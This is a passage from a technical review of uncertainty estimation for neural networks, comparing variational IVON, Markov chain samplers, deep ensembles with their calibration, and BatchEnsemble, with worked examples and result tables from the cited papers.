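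If one Gaussian is not enough, a mixture of several can be used. An early version of Multi-IVON, which does this, won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which the organisers had computed on hundreds of specialised chips. A mixture of five Gaussians addresses the problem of having only one solution, but it takes five training runs, so it loses the main attraction of the single Gaussian, which was that training took little compute. The weights within each Gaussian are also still independent. On CIFAR-10 the mixture beat the deep ensemble by 0.8 percentage points of accuracy and 0.019 nats, but its ECE was higher. The objection therefore still has force for inputs far from the training data, because a good ECE on ordinary test images and a toy example are both weak evidence about such inputs.

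### Divergence and batch normalisation

IVON can also fail to train. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, used it to fit a one-dimensional curve with an 83-weight network and 200 training examples. They tuned its settings on one dataset and then applied the best ones to 20 others, each with its own random seed. Training diverged on 14 of the 20. On the other six, the median NLL outside the range of the training data was 2.11, compared with 0.79 over all 20 for the method the paper proposes.

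The 14 failures are limited evidence against IVON. Herbrich and colleagues used a β₂ of 0.9999, which Shen and colleagues warn can make training unstable, and they report no search over h₀. They also give the size of their search as 128, 160 and 54 settings in different places. On the dataset they used for tuning, IVON did better than their own method, with an NLL of −0.40 against 0.54. The problem is also far from the conditions for which Shen and colleagues designed IVON. Because σ is 1/√(N(h + δ)), having few training examples makes the perturbations large. With 200 examples and h + δ at 0.1, σ is 0.22, while the ImageNet runs began at 0.004.

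The failures are still informative, since uncertainty about the weights is greatest on small datasets. A diagonal Laplace approximation did not fail on the same task and reached a median NLL of 0.77. Shen and colleagues' experiments also show that IVON needs suitable settings. With h₀ at 0.001, ResNet-20 did no better than random guessing on CIFAR-10, although the same value worked for GPT-2, where they also limited the size of each update.

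In practice, IVON also does not work well with batch normalisation, a component of most standard image classifiers. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current mini-batch, and at prediction it uses averages of these statistics stored during training. Shen and colleagues leave the cause open. One plausible explanation is that each weight draw produces slightly different statistics, so the stored averages do not fit any particular draw. SWAG has the same difficulty, so it recomputes the statistics for every draw, which accounts for part of its computation. For their ImageNet runs, Shen and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in ResNet-50 with filter response normalisation. Someone with an existing image classifier may therefore have to change its architecture before switching to IVON, whereas the Laplace approximation can use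 the trained network as it is.

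## The case for sampling the posterior with Markov chains

Variational inference, Laplace and SWAG all fix the shape of the distribution over the weights in advance, nearly always as a Gaussian. Sommer and Rügamer think researchers should stop refining such shapes and sample the posterior itself. A Markov chain needs only the gradient of log p(θ | D), or ratios of posterior probabilities, and the intractable constant p(D) drops out of both. The chain produces draws of the weights, which can follow a curved ridge or split into separate regions without anyone specifying that shape beforehand.

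Computing time used to be the decisive argument against sampling the posterior with Markov chains. Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling once took 10 or 100 times as long as training, but now takes about as long as training did, provided each chain has a good starting point. If they are right, the main reason for approximating the posterior with a rigid shape no longer holds. Both helped develop some of the samplers they recommend, so the case depends on how these samplers work and what the original experiments measured.

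### Gradient descent with noise

The simplest sampler of this kind is the Langevin update:

θ ← θ + (ε/2) ∇ log p(θ | D) + √ε · z

Here ε is the step size and z is fresh standard normal noise for every weight. Without the noise, the weights would climb to the nearest peak of the posterior and stay there. The noise keeps them moving, and the gradient pushes them back when they drift into improbable regions.

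Suppose a single weight has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and variance 1. With step size ε, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ε/2 and adds noise of variance ε, so the weight's variance settles at 1/(1 − ε/4). This is a third too large at ε = 1, about 3% too large at ε = 0.1, and about 0.25% too large at ε = 0.01. But smaller steps make the chain slower. Its correlation with the starting point takes about 20 steps to fall to 0.37 at ε = 0.1, and about 200 at ε = 0.01.

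The gradient in this formula requires a pass through all the training data at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with an estimate from a mini-batch of n examples out of N:

θ ← θ + (ε/2) [∇ log p(θ) + (N/n) Σᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + √ε · z

The update now has two sources of noise. If the mini-batch gradient has variance V, it adds ε²V/4 to the variance of each step, while the deliberate noise adds ε. The first is εV/4 times the second, so the deliberate noise dominates once ε is small enough. Welling and Teh therefore shrink the step size towards zero. The algorithm behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent early on and later becomes a sampler, without any change to the formula.

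The required step size can be very small, because V grows as N²/n. With 50,000 examples, mini-batches of 500 and a variance of 1 between the gradients of single examples, V is 5 million. Keeping the mini-batch noise below 1% of the deliberate noise then requires a step size under 10⁻⁸. Welling and Teh admitted that the method was "not a silver bullet". At the step size where sampling properly begins, crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/n steps, roughly one pass through the dataset, and the chain slows further as the steps shrink. Their tests used no deep networks, and the largest dataset, for logistic regression, had 123 input features.

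### Momentum, and the correction that samplers leave out

A Langevin chain wanders, so its distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo adds momentum, which lets the weights travel in long curves. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces it to a 1987 paper by Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth. One can picture a ball rolling without friction over a surface whose height is −log p(θ | D). Each iteration does the following:

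1. Draw a random momentum r for every weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the motion in small steps. Each one updates the momentum by half a step using the gradient, moves the weights a full step, and updates the momentum by another half step.
3. Compute how much the total energy, −log p(θ | D) + ‖r‖²/2, has changed between start and end. Call the change ΔH.
4. Accept the end point with probability exp(−ΔH), or with certainty if the energy fell. Otherwise stay at the start and count it again as a draw.

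Frictionless motion conserves energy, so with an exact simulation the acceptance probability would be 1, as *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) points out. Rejections occur only because the simulation uses finite steps. The accept-or-reject rule, called the Metropolis–Hastings correction, removes the bias those steps would otherwise introduce. With this correction, the single weight above would end up with a variance of exactly 1.

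For large networks, most practitioners drop the correction, partly because computing the energy takes a pass through the whole dataset and partly because the energy errors of millions of weights add up. Suppose the errors are independent and their total has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a network with 100 weights. The sampler then accepts about 96% of its proposals. At the same step size, the standard deviation is 1 for 10,000 weights, and acceptance falls to 62%. For a million weights, the standard deviation is 10, and the sampler accepts fewer than one proposal in a million. Keeping acceptance high requires smaller steps as the network grows, which slows the chain.

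Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, argue that the correction is not worthwhile. The error in a sampled average comes from the chain's poor starting point, too few draws, and the finite step size. A slightly smaller step makes the last error negligible compared with the other two, whereas the correction increases those two by slowing the chain.

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*. They fitted logistic regression to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with and without the correction. Calibration was essentially the same, but the corrected sampler needed steps 100 times smaller. Logistic regression has a posterior with a single peak, so it is only a plausible guess that the result holds for deep networks.

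Even without the correction, mini-batch noise interferes with Hamiltonian sampling by acting as an extra force that can push the weights far from the posterior. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes the usual remedy, a friction term that removes the added energy. The resulting method is stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC).

### Train first, then sample

A chain that starts from random weights can get stuck where the posterior probability is tiny. The current recipe avoids this by training several networks in the ordinary way and starting one chain from each, so that each chain begins in a region of high posterior probability and explores from there.

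In the 2025 version, MILE, the chains use microcanonical Langevin dynamics. The weights move at constant speed, and the gradient changes only their direction. Energy should again stay constant, so its drift from step to step measures the simulation's error, and the sampler can tune its step size to keep the drift low. This replaces the Metropolis–Hastings correction and takes less computation, but it only limits the bias and doesn't remove it. Each chain starts with the step size of the optimiser that trained the network. It runs 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 of sampling, and the user keeps every tenth or hundredth set of weights.

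A fixed number of steps also makes the amount of computation predictable. MILE computes 120,000 gradients per chain, while the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, needed about 1.1 million on the larger problems. On six small tabular datasets, MILE's sampling phase took between 0.95 and 4 times as long as training the networks. Paulin and colleagues made twice as many passes through the data when sampling as when training.

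MILE computes every gradient on the full dataset, which kept the networks small, and the largest had 106,190 weights. On Fashion-MNIST, MILE reached an NLL of 0.216 with a convolutional network of 61,706 weights, compared with 0.227 for the deep ensemble its chains started from. With an attention network of 68,448 weights that classified film reviews, MILE and the ensemble both reached 0.544.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted the method to mini-batches. In microcanonical dynamics, noise of any strength leaves the sampled distribution unchanged if it is equally strong in every direction, so mini-batch noise that met this condition might replace the deliberately added noise. In practice, mini-batch noise is much stronger for some weights than for others, and they proved that this shifts the distribution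 away from the posterior. Their sampler, pSMILE, rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian test problem with uneven noise, the rescaling cut their measure of squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038.

Large networks needed a second fix, in which pSMILE cancels a step and resets the momentum to zero if the step's energy error exceeds the estimated 98th percentile of recent errors. It also shrinks the step size by 2% after large errors and raises it by 2% after very small ones. Removing the cancellation rule from a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The rule resembles the Metropolis–Hastings correction but has none of its guarantees, because it discards about 2% of steps using a fixed percentile cutoff.

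Paulin and colleagues use Langevin dynamics with momentum and friction. Their sampler, SMS-UBU, goes through the mini-batches in a random order and then through the same mini-batches in reverse, so that much of the error from using one mini-batch at a time cancels. They proved that, for single-peaked posteriors, the remaining bias falls with the square of the step size. Deep networks don't have single-peaked posteriors, so the chains sample an altered one. It includes the extra penalty

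‖θ − θ*‖² / (2ρ²), with ρ ≈ 0.14,

where θ* is an average of the weights from the last passes of training. The penalty ties each chain to the neighbourhood of its starting network. This gives up part of the freedom that Sommer and Rügamer advertise, because the draws can take any shape near θ* but a Gaussian factor limits how far they spread.

### Results on image classifiers

Sommer and Rügamer base their case for larger networks partly on three vision experiments. The table gives the figures from the original papers. Cyclical Langevin is a mini-batch Langevin sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

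| Network and data | Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble of 8 | 89.95 | 0.303 |
| | SGHMC, 8 chains | 91.04 | 0.291 |
| | Cyclical Langevin, 8 chains | 91.40 | 0.258 |
| | pSMILE, 8 chains | 91.35 | 0.260 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights, Imagenette | Deep ensemble of 4 | 76.88 | 0.986 |
| | SGHMC, 4 chains | 75.78 | 0.784 |
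| | Cyclical Langevin, 4 chains | 76.38 | 0.782 |
| | pSMILE, 4 chains | 77.32 | 0.771 |
| Convolutional network, 73 million weights, CIFAR-10 | One network, Adam | 87.34 | 0.548 |
| | One network, weight averaging | 89.43 | 0.562 |
| | SMS-UBU, one chain | 89.79 | 0.309 |

(For the first two networks, the NLL is the paper's log predictive density with its sign reversed. The column that the paper itself heads "NLL" holds a different quantity.)

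All the samplers beat the deep ensemble on NLL. On the vision transformer, accuracy hardly changed while NLL fell by about 0.2 nats, so nearly all of the gain came from better probabilities. The choice of sampler mattered less. On ResNet-18, the difference between cyclical Langevin and pSMILE was well within the variation between runs, which suggests that exploring around trained networks helps more than the microcanonical dynamics do. The chains ran for additional steps, and the ensembles got no extra computation to match.

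The ResNet-18 baseline is also weak. In the IVON experiments, a single ResNet-20 trained with plain SGD beat this ensemble on both accuracy and NLL, even though a ResNet-20 is about a fortieth the size of a ResNet-18. Different training recipes probably explain the gap. A sampler that improves on undertrained or overconfident networks might add less to well-trained ones.

The fall from 0.56 to 0.31 on the 73-million-weight network is the most striking result, but it comes from the weakest comparison. Paulin and colleagues made four runs, without the usual random alterations of the training images, and compared the chain only with single networks. Accuracy rose by less than half a point, so the averaged network's main problem was overconfidence. Adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, fell from 0.014 to 0.005. They did not test the chain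 against temperature scaling, which often corrects such overconfidence. Their smaller experiments provide stronger evidence. Across 64 runs on networks of 0.9 to 1.6 million weights, ensembles of chains were clearly better calibrated than weight-averaged ensembles with the same number of members.

Sommer and Rügamer add that sampling also beat variational inference and Laplace on ResNet-18. The original figures, which compare single chains with single approximations, support this only in part:

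| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, no ensembling | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.41 | 0.439 |
| Laplace | 89.15 | 0.453 |
| IVON | 87.35 | 1.616 |
| pSMILE | 88.58 | 0.355 |

Laplace was slightly more accurate than pSMILE, but its NLL was much worse. IVON's NLL of 1.6 seems to come from a failed configuration, since it is nearly four times that of the ordinary network, and a well-tuned IVON beat SGD on this dataset in its developers' tests. Sommer and colleagues used IVON's default settings, and its calibration depends heavily on the starting curvature. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well variational inference can perform.

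### Convergence, settings and size

A Markov chain is certain to represent the posterior only after infinitely many steps, and nobody can tell how far a finite chain is from that point. The usual check is to run several chains and see whether their results are similar. This check can mislead for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings, so two chains can differ in every weight and still represent the same function. Sommer and Rügamer concede that no one can guarantee convergence for a large network. They call sampling an approximate method like the others but defend it as the better approximation.

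That is a reasonable reply, but it gives up the guarantee that once set Markov chains apart, which is that their draws eventually come from the posterior. If the chains have not converged, their draws come from some unknown distribution around the starting networks, and test scores are the only evidence in its favour. Paulin and colleagues found close agreement between chains, but these chains started from perturbed copies of the same network, sampled the distribution with the added penalty, and were compared on average training loss. Even convergence within each region does not ensure the right balance between regions, because the standard recipe gives every chain equal influence, whereas the posterior would weight each region by the probability it contains. Sommer and Rügamer mention better weighting as a promising extension.

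The performance of these samplers can depend strongly on step size. On the vision transformer, pSMILE had its best NLL of 0.771 at a step size of 0.15. At 0.20, NLL rose to 1.059 and accuracy dropped to 70%, both worse than the plain ensemble. Cyclical Langevin diverged when its peak step size was five times the best value. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that mini-batch samplers are often sensitive to mini-batch size and gradient noise.

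Sommer and Rügamer agree that this holds for all mini-batch samplers, and they ask researchers to publish their tuning experience and their failures. Automatic tuning already helps somewhat. On a character-level language model with 10.8 million weights, a step size ten times too large raised SGHMC's perplexity from 4.3 to 10.9, but pSMILE's only from 4.3 to 4.4. The 2026 paper recommends leaving every other setting at its default and trying initial step sizes over three or four orders of magnitude, using short chains to rule out the bad ones. This is manageable for a ResNet-18, but even a short search requires substantial compute for a network that takes weeks to train.

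The remaining objection is network size. The largest network sampled in full in Sommer and Rügamer's survey of results has 73 million weights, about a tenth as many as the largest GPT-2 model trained with IVON. Some object that nobody could store many copies of a model like GPT-5. Sommer and Rügamer answer that an organisation able to train one could also afford the storage, and they regard the forward passes needed for each prediction as the more serious bottleneck. They argue mainly for sampling mid-sized networks. For larger ones, they propose freezing the pretrained weights and sampling only a small added part, such as a LoRA adapter (a low-rank update to the weight matrices). Researchers have already used this kind of partial sampling on Llama 3.

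## The case for training several networks independently

The samplers with the best results start each chain from a separately trained network. A deep ensemble leaves out the chains and averages the predictions of the trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this method for estimating uncertainty and hoped its simplicity would draw more people to non-Bayesian methods. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard among the methods they survey. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of variational methods, an ensemble of five had better accuracy, NLL and Brier score than any method that trained only one network.

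### The procedure and its price

Building a deep ensemble takes three steps:

1. Choose an architecture and training settings that work for one network.
2. Train that network M times on all the training data, each time with new random starting weights and a new order of examples.
3. Run each new input through all M networks and average the probabilities.

Training several networks independently avoids choosing a prior, fitting a width for each weight and keeping a sampler stable. The training runs don't communicate, so M machines can train M networks in about the time one machine needs to train one. Older ensemble methods gave each member a different resample of the data, but this often harms deep networks because each member learns from fewer distinct examples.

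Training computation, memory and prediction computation all grow in proportion to M, the number of networks. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 15 minutes and an ensemble of four in 75 minutes. The single network had 11.2 million weights and the ensemble had 44.7 million.

Ensembles need almost no extra tuning. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) trained ensembles of four image classifiers, with 2.7 million weights each, on CIFAR-10. A single network had an NLL of 0.160. The ensemble reached 0.129 with the weight decay that was best for a single network, and 0.127 with the weight decay that was best for the ensemble. When to stop training mattered more than weight decay. Training all members until the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving took them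 past the point that was best for each alone, but it lowered the ensemble's error and NLL on all four datasets, which covered images, molecular graphs, tables and text.

### Why the members disagree

Averaging helps only if the members make different mistakes, and it is not obvious that they will when they share the same architecture and data. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, attribute the differences between members to the many separate valleys in the training loss. They compared both weights and predictions, and found that networks with different random starts made clearly different predictions, while networks from a single training run, or sampled from the region around it, made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart.

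This counts against the defence of single Gaussians that even a small region of weight space can contain many different functions, at least for the ways of exploring a single region that Fort and colleagues tried. It also limits how much computation can be saved by training one network part of the way and then branching it into several. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues that, after some point early in training, copies of a network end up in the same valley even if they see the remaining examples in different orders. The loss then stays low along a straight line between the copies' weights. Ensemble members that branch after this point probably lose much of their variety.

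### Calibrated members, underconfident average

Suppose three networks answer yes-or-no questions, always with 80% confidence, and their errors are independent. Each is right 80% of the time, so each is perfectly calibrated.

All three networks agree on 52% of the questions, where their average confidence is 80% but they are right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48% they split two to one. Their average confidence in the majority answer is then (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 60%, but the majority is right 80% of the time. Averaging therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% while lowering mean confidence from 80% to 70.4%. The ensemble's ECE is 0.19, compared with zero for each member, although its NLL improves from 0.50 to 0.41 nats. Agreement between independent networks is evidence that they are right, and a plain average does not account for it.

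Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived the size of this effect for questions with two answers. Let p be the predicted probability of the first answer, and let y be 1 if that answer is true and 0 otherwise. They define

D = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)],

the actual squared error minus the squared error that a calibrated forecaster would expect. D is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an average of M networks,

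D(average) = mean D of the members − (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²].

The last term is the members' disagreement. In the example, the members have D = 0 and the ensemble has D = −0.077. Any disagreement among calibrated members therefore makes their average underconfident, and more disagreement makes it more underconfident. Real networks share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent.

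In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) reached a similar conclusion for any number of classes. An ensemble's confidence in its chosen answer is the mean of the probabilities its members assign to that answer, and no member assigns it a higher probability than it assigns to its own top answer. The ensemble's mean confidence is therefore at most the members' mean confidence, which equals their mean accuracy if they are calibrated overall. People build ensembles to be more accurate than their average member, and whenever an ensemble of calibrated members achieves this, it must be underconfident.

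Many early studies missed this because their networks were overconfident. Averaging lowered the confidence, and the two errors partly cancelled. Rahaman and Thiery separated them with ResNets trained on the full CIFAR-100 dataset:

| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4 | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8 | 0.021 | 1.07 |
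| Ensemble of calibrated networks | 78.4 | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble calibrated after averaging | 78.4 | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members before combining them more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, from 0.059 to 0.132. Members can also be well calibrated or underconfident without that step, for example after training with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. With mixup and 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 0.073 for a single network to 0.124 for an ensemble of four and 0.139 for an ensemble of fifteen.

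The problem also affects other kinds of averaging. In the same paper, averaging raised SWAG's ECE from 0.033 to 0.055 on CIFAR-100 with mixup, and Monte Carlo dropout's from 0.049 to 0.091. The same problem probably explains why Multi-IVON, the mixture of five IVON models, had a better NLL than a single IVON model but a worse ECE.

### Calibrating the ensemble as a whole

The remedy in the last row of the table is to average the networks' probabilities first and calibrate afterwards. Calibration raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, using the temperature T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. With T = 1/3 in the three-network example, 0.8 becomes 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.985, which equals the observed accuracy, and 0.6 becomes 0.77. ECE falls from 0.19 to 0.014. Because T is below 1, calibration sharpens the ensemble's predictions,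 whereas an overconfident single network needs a T above 1.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead applied one shared temperature to every member before averaging, and chose it by the ensemble's NLL. The two versions gave nearly identical results. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data held out, the ensemble's ECE was 0.009 without scaling, 0.013 when each member had its own temperature, and 0.005 with the shared temperature.

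A shared temperature did not help everywhere. On a set of 4,110 molecular graphs, with 20% of the training data held out, it raised ECE from 0.039 to 0.048, although NLL fell slightly. Choosing T by NLL therefore does not guarantee a lower ECE, particularly on a dataset this small. Holding out more data also leaves less for training, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out 1–5% was enough in most cases.

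A single temperature has a further limitation, which is that it moves all predictions in the same direction. An ensemble may be too cautious where it has plenty of data and too confident where it has little. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, therefore fits two constants. If fₘ is the vector of raw class scores from member m and f̄ is the mean over the members, the calibrated prediction is the average over m of

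softmax( [f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁ ),

where softmax is the usual function that turns scores into probabilities. The constant c₁ acts as a temperature, while c₂ stretches or shrinks the members' disagreement.

Suppose there are two possible answers and c₁ = 1. If three members all give a score difference of 2, the average prediction is 88% whatever c₂ is. If they give 3, 2 and 1, the average is 85% with c₂ = 1. Raising c₂ to 3 spreads the differences to 5, 2 and −1, and the average drops to 71%. Raising c₂ thus lowers confidence mainly where the members already disagree.

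Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on twelve text-classification datasets, with ensembles selected from a large pool of fine-tuned models. It cut NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL beat fifty models with ordinary temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction. Heiss and colleagues call the paper preliminary, and their calibration sets were rather large. With only a few dozen held-out examples, fitting a second constant could make predictions worse.

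### The dispute over whether an ensemble is Bayesian

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) notes that several papers have followed Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in classing ensembles as non-Bayesian. It argues that, under stated assumptions, ensembles are an approximate Bayesian method. Wilson and Izmailov had also argued for the Bayesian view in 2020, on the grounds that the aim of Bayesian inference is the model average, an integral over weights. Five networks from five different valleys of the loss can estimate that integral better than many draws from one valley, because draws that make nearly the same predictions add little.

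The trouble with this argument is that an ensemble weights each valley by how often training ends there, rather than by its posterior probability. Gradient descent takes each network into whichever valley its starting weights lie above. Suppose 80% of random starts lead to valley A and 20% to valley B, but A holds only 30% of the posterior probability and B holds the other 70%. If the networks in A give an answer 90% probability and those in B give it 40%, the ensemble's prediction approaches 80% as networks are added, while averaging over the two valleys by posterior probability gives 55%.

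Independent training also does nothing to stop the members from ending up alike. To address this, D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed repulsive ensembles in 2021, which add a term to each training step that pushes the members' weights or predictions apart. They showed that, with a suitable term, the members move towards the true posterior.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, put all of these methods into one framework. The training loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent can end at many different points. But the expected loss E_q[loss] is linear in the distribution q, so minimising it over all possible distributions is a convex problem. Adding KL(q ‖ prior) gives the variational objective, whose only minimum is the exact posterior when the shape of q is unrestricted. Gradient descent on this objective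 adds noise and a pull towards the prior to every member's path, which turns the ensemble into a set of Langevin chains. A deep ensemble minimises the expected loss without the KL term, which would stop the distribution from collapsing onto single points, so each member settles at a local minimum of the loss.

By this account, a plain ensemble does not approximate the posterior under a prior chosen in advance. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) makes it Bayesian by learning the prior from the data. If the prior puts equal probability on the M trained networks and none anywhere else, and they all fit the data equally well, the posterior gives each network probability 1/M and the Bayesian average is exactly the ensemble. The mathematics is sound, but it gives little reason to expect good calibration. The calibration guarantee for exact inference assumes that the prior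 is the true one, and there is no reason to think that a prior built from the trained networks is. The dispute has been more useful for suggesting additions to ensembles, such as noise, repulsion or better weights.

### Whether one larger network would do

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues compared ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy. They did so because an ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as each member, and a larger single network would usually be more accurate than one member too. They found that the larger networks could match the ensembles' uncertainty estimates and their robustness to shifted data. Disagreement between members was also less informative than it seemed, because it largely reflected the limits of small networks. It was greatest on the inputs where a larger single network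 improved most on a small one.

This weakens the usual explanation of why ensembles work, since a single network sits in one valley and has no other members to disagree with. It is a weaker argument against using ensembles, because anyone with a working training script can run it four more times, whereas a larger network may need new settings and a machine with more memory. Several small networks can also train on separate machines that would each be too small for the large one.

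### BatchEnsemble, and a test of it in 2026

If several full networks require too much memory, they could share most of their weights. Wen, Tran and Ba proposed a way to do this in 2020 called BatchEnsemble. Each layer has one shared weight matrix W, and member i has two vectors of its own, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The weight in row a and column b is therefore the shared weight times the a-th entry of rᵢ and the b-th entry of sᵢ. The matrix rᵢ sᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024. Four members need about 266,000 numbers, compared with just over a million for four separate layers.

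The computer can multiply the input by sᵢ, apply W, and multiply the output by rᵢ without ever building Wᵢ. It can also stack copies of an input, one per member, and process them together in one forward pass. This saves memory and often time, but each member still needs its own multiplication by W, so the amount of arithmetic per prediction hardly falls.

In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a single network. All the methods used ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. Both ensembles had four members, and dropout used four passes. The tests used ordinary CIFAR-10 images, severely corrupted versions of them, and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions,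 in nats. The SVHN score is the probability that a CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than an SVHN image.

| | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** accuracy (%) | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| NLL | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.152 |
| ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Disagreement | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| **Corrupted CIFAR-10** accuracy (%) | 55.8 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 57.5 |
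| NLL | 2.545 | 2.054 | 2.357 | 1.682 |
| ECE | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| Disagreement | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| **SVHN** score | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Disagreement | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's results stayed close to the single network's throughout. Disagreement among its members was about a twentieth of that in the deep ensemble, even on house numbers, where every answer is wrong. On MNIST, with a much smaller network, the members had almost identical weights and predictions. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time, taking 61 minutes compared with 75 for the deep ensemble, because Zamyatin and colleagues trained every member on every example. The original scheme divides each mini-batch among the members, which is faster but gives each member only a quarter of the data at each step.

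Zamyatin and colleagues correctly point out that the rank-one form can reach only a tiny fraction of the weight settings available to four separate networks, but this doesn't prove that the members must agree. Their agreement could also come from the starting values of r and s. In this test, those values came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so nearly all of them were positive, and any two members began with the same sign on more than nine weights in ten. If the entries instead start as +1 or −1 at random, two members begin with opposite signs on about half of their weights, which makes them very different networks.

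Fredsgaard and Schmidt had compared these choices on CIFAR-10 two months earlier, with four members and one validation set for all of them:

| | Error (%) | NLL | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 11.0 | 0.440 | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| BatchEnsemble, normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 10.2 | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| BatchEnsemble, random signs | 7.9 | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.106 |
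| Deep ensemble | 6.7 | 0.221 | 0.014 | 0.086 |

With random signs as starting values, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than the deep ensemble's, and most of the gap in NLL and ECE disappeared. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the better results in the original BatchEnsemble paper largely to its wider, deeper networks and longer training. Network size and training length can't be the whole explanation, because Fredsgaard and Schmidt's network had only a quarter as many weights as ResNet-18 and trained for about 40 passes through the data instead of 75. The January test is therefore good evidence against BatchEnsemble with normally distributed starting values, which some very large models have also used, but much weaker evidence against shared weights in general. Neither paper tried random signs on corrupted images or on SVHN, where the disagreement would matter most.

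## The case for one network and one forward pass

BatchEnsemble saves memory but hardly any arithmetic per prediction. On a phone, or in a car that has to react within milliseconds, running even a few members may take too long. Liu, Padhy and colleagues give this as a main reason to improve a single network instead of averaging several (*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, 2022). They add that averaging cannot fix a fault that all the members share. If every network is very confident about inputs far from the training data, their average is too.

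Extra forward passes often do little to help catch ordinary mistakes. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They removed the most uncertain test images step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive, although some ensemble-based methods beat it. A deep ensemble was clearly better at detecting images unlike those in ImageNet, such as close-ups of textures. A single-pass method therefore has to correct the confidence on familiar inputs and lower it on unfamiliar ones.

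### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling handles the familiar inputs with one number. It divides every raw class score z by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

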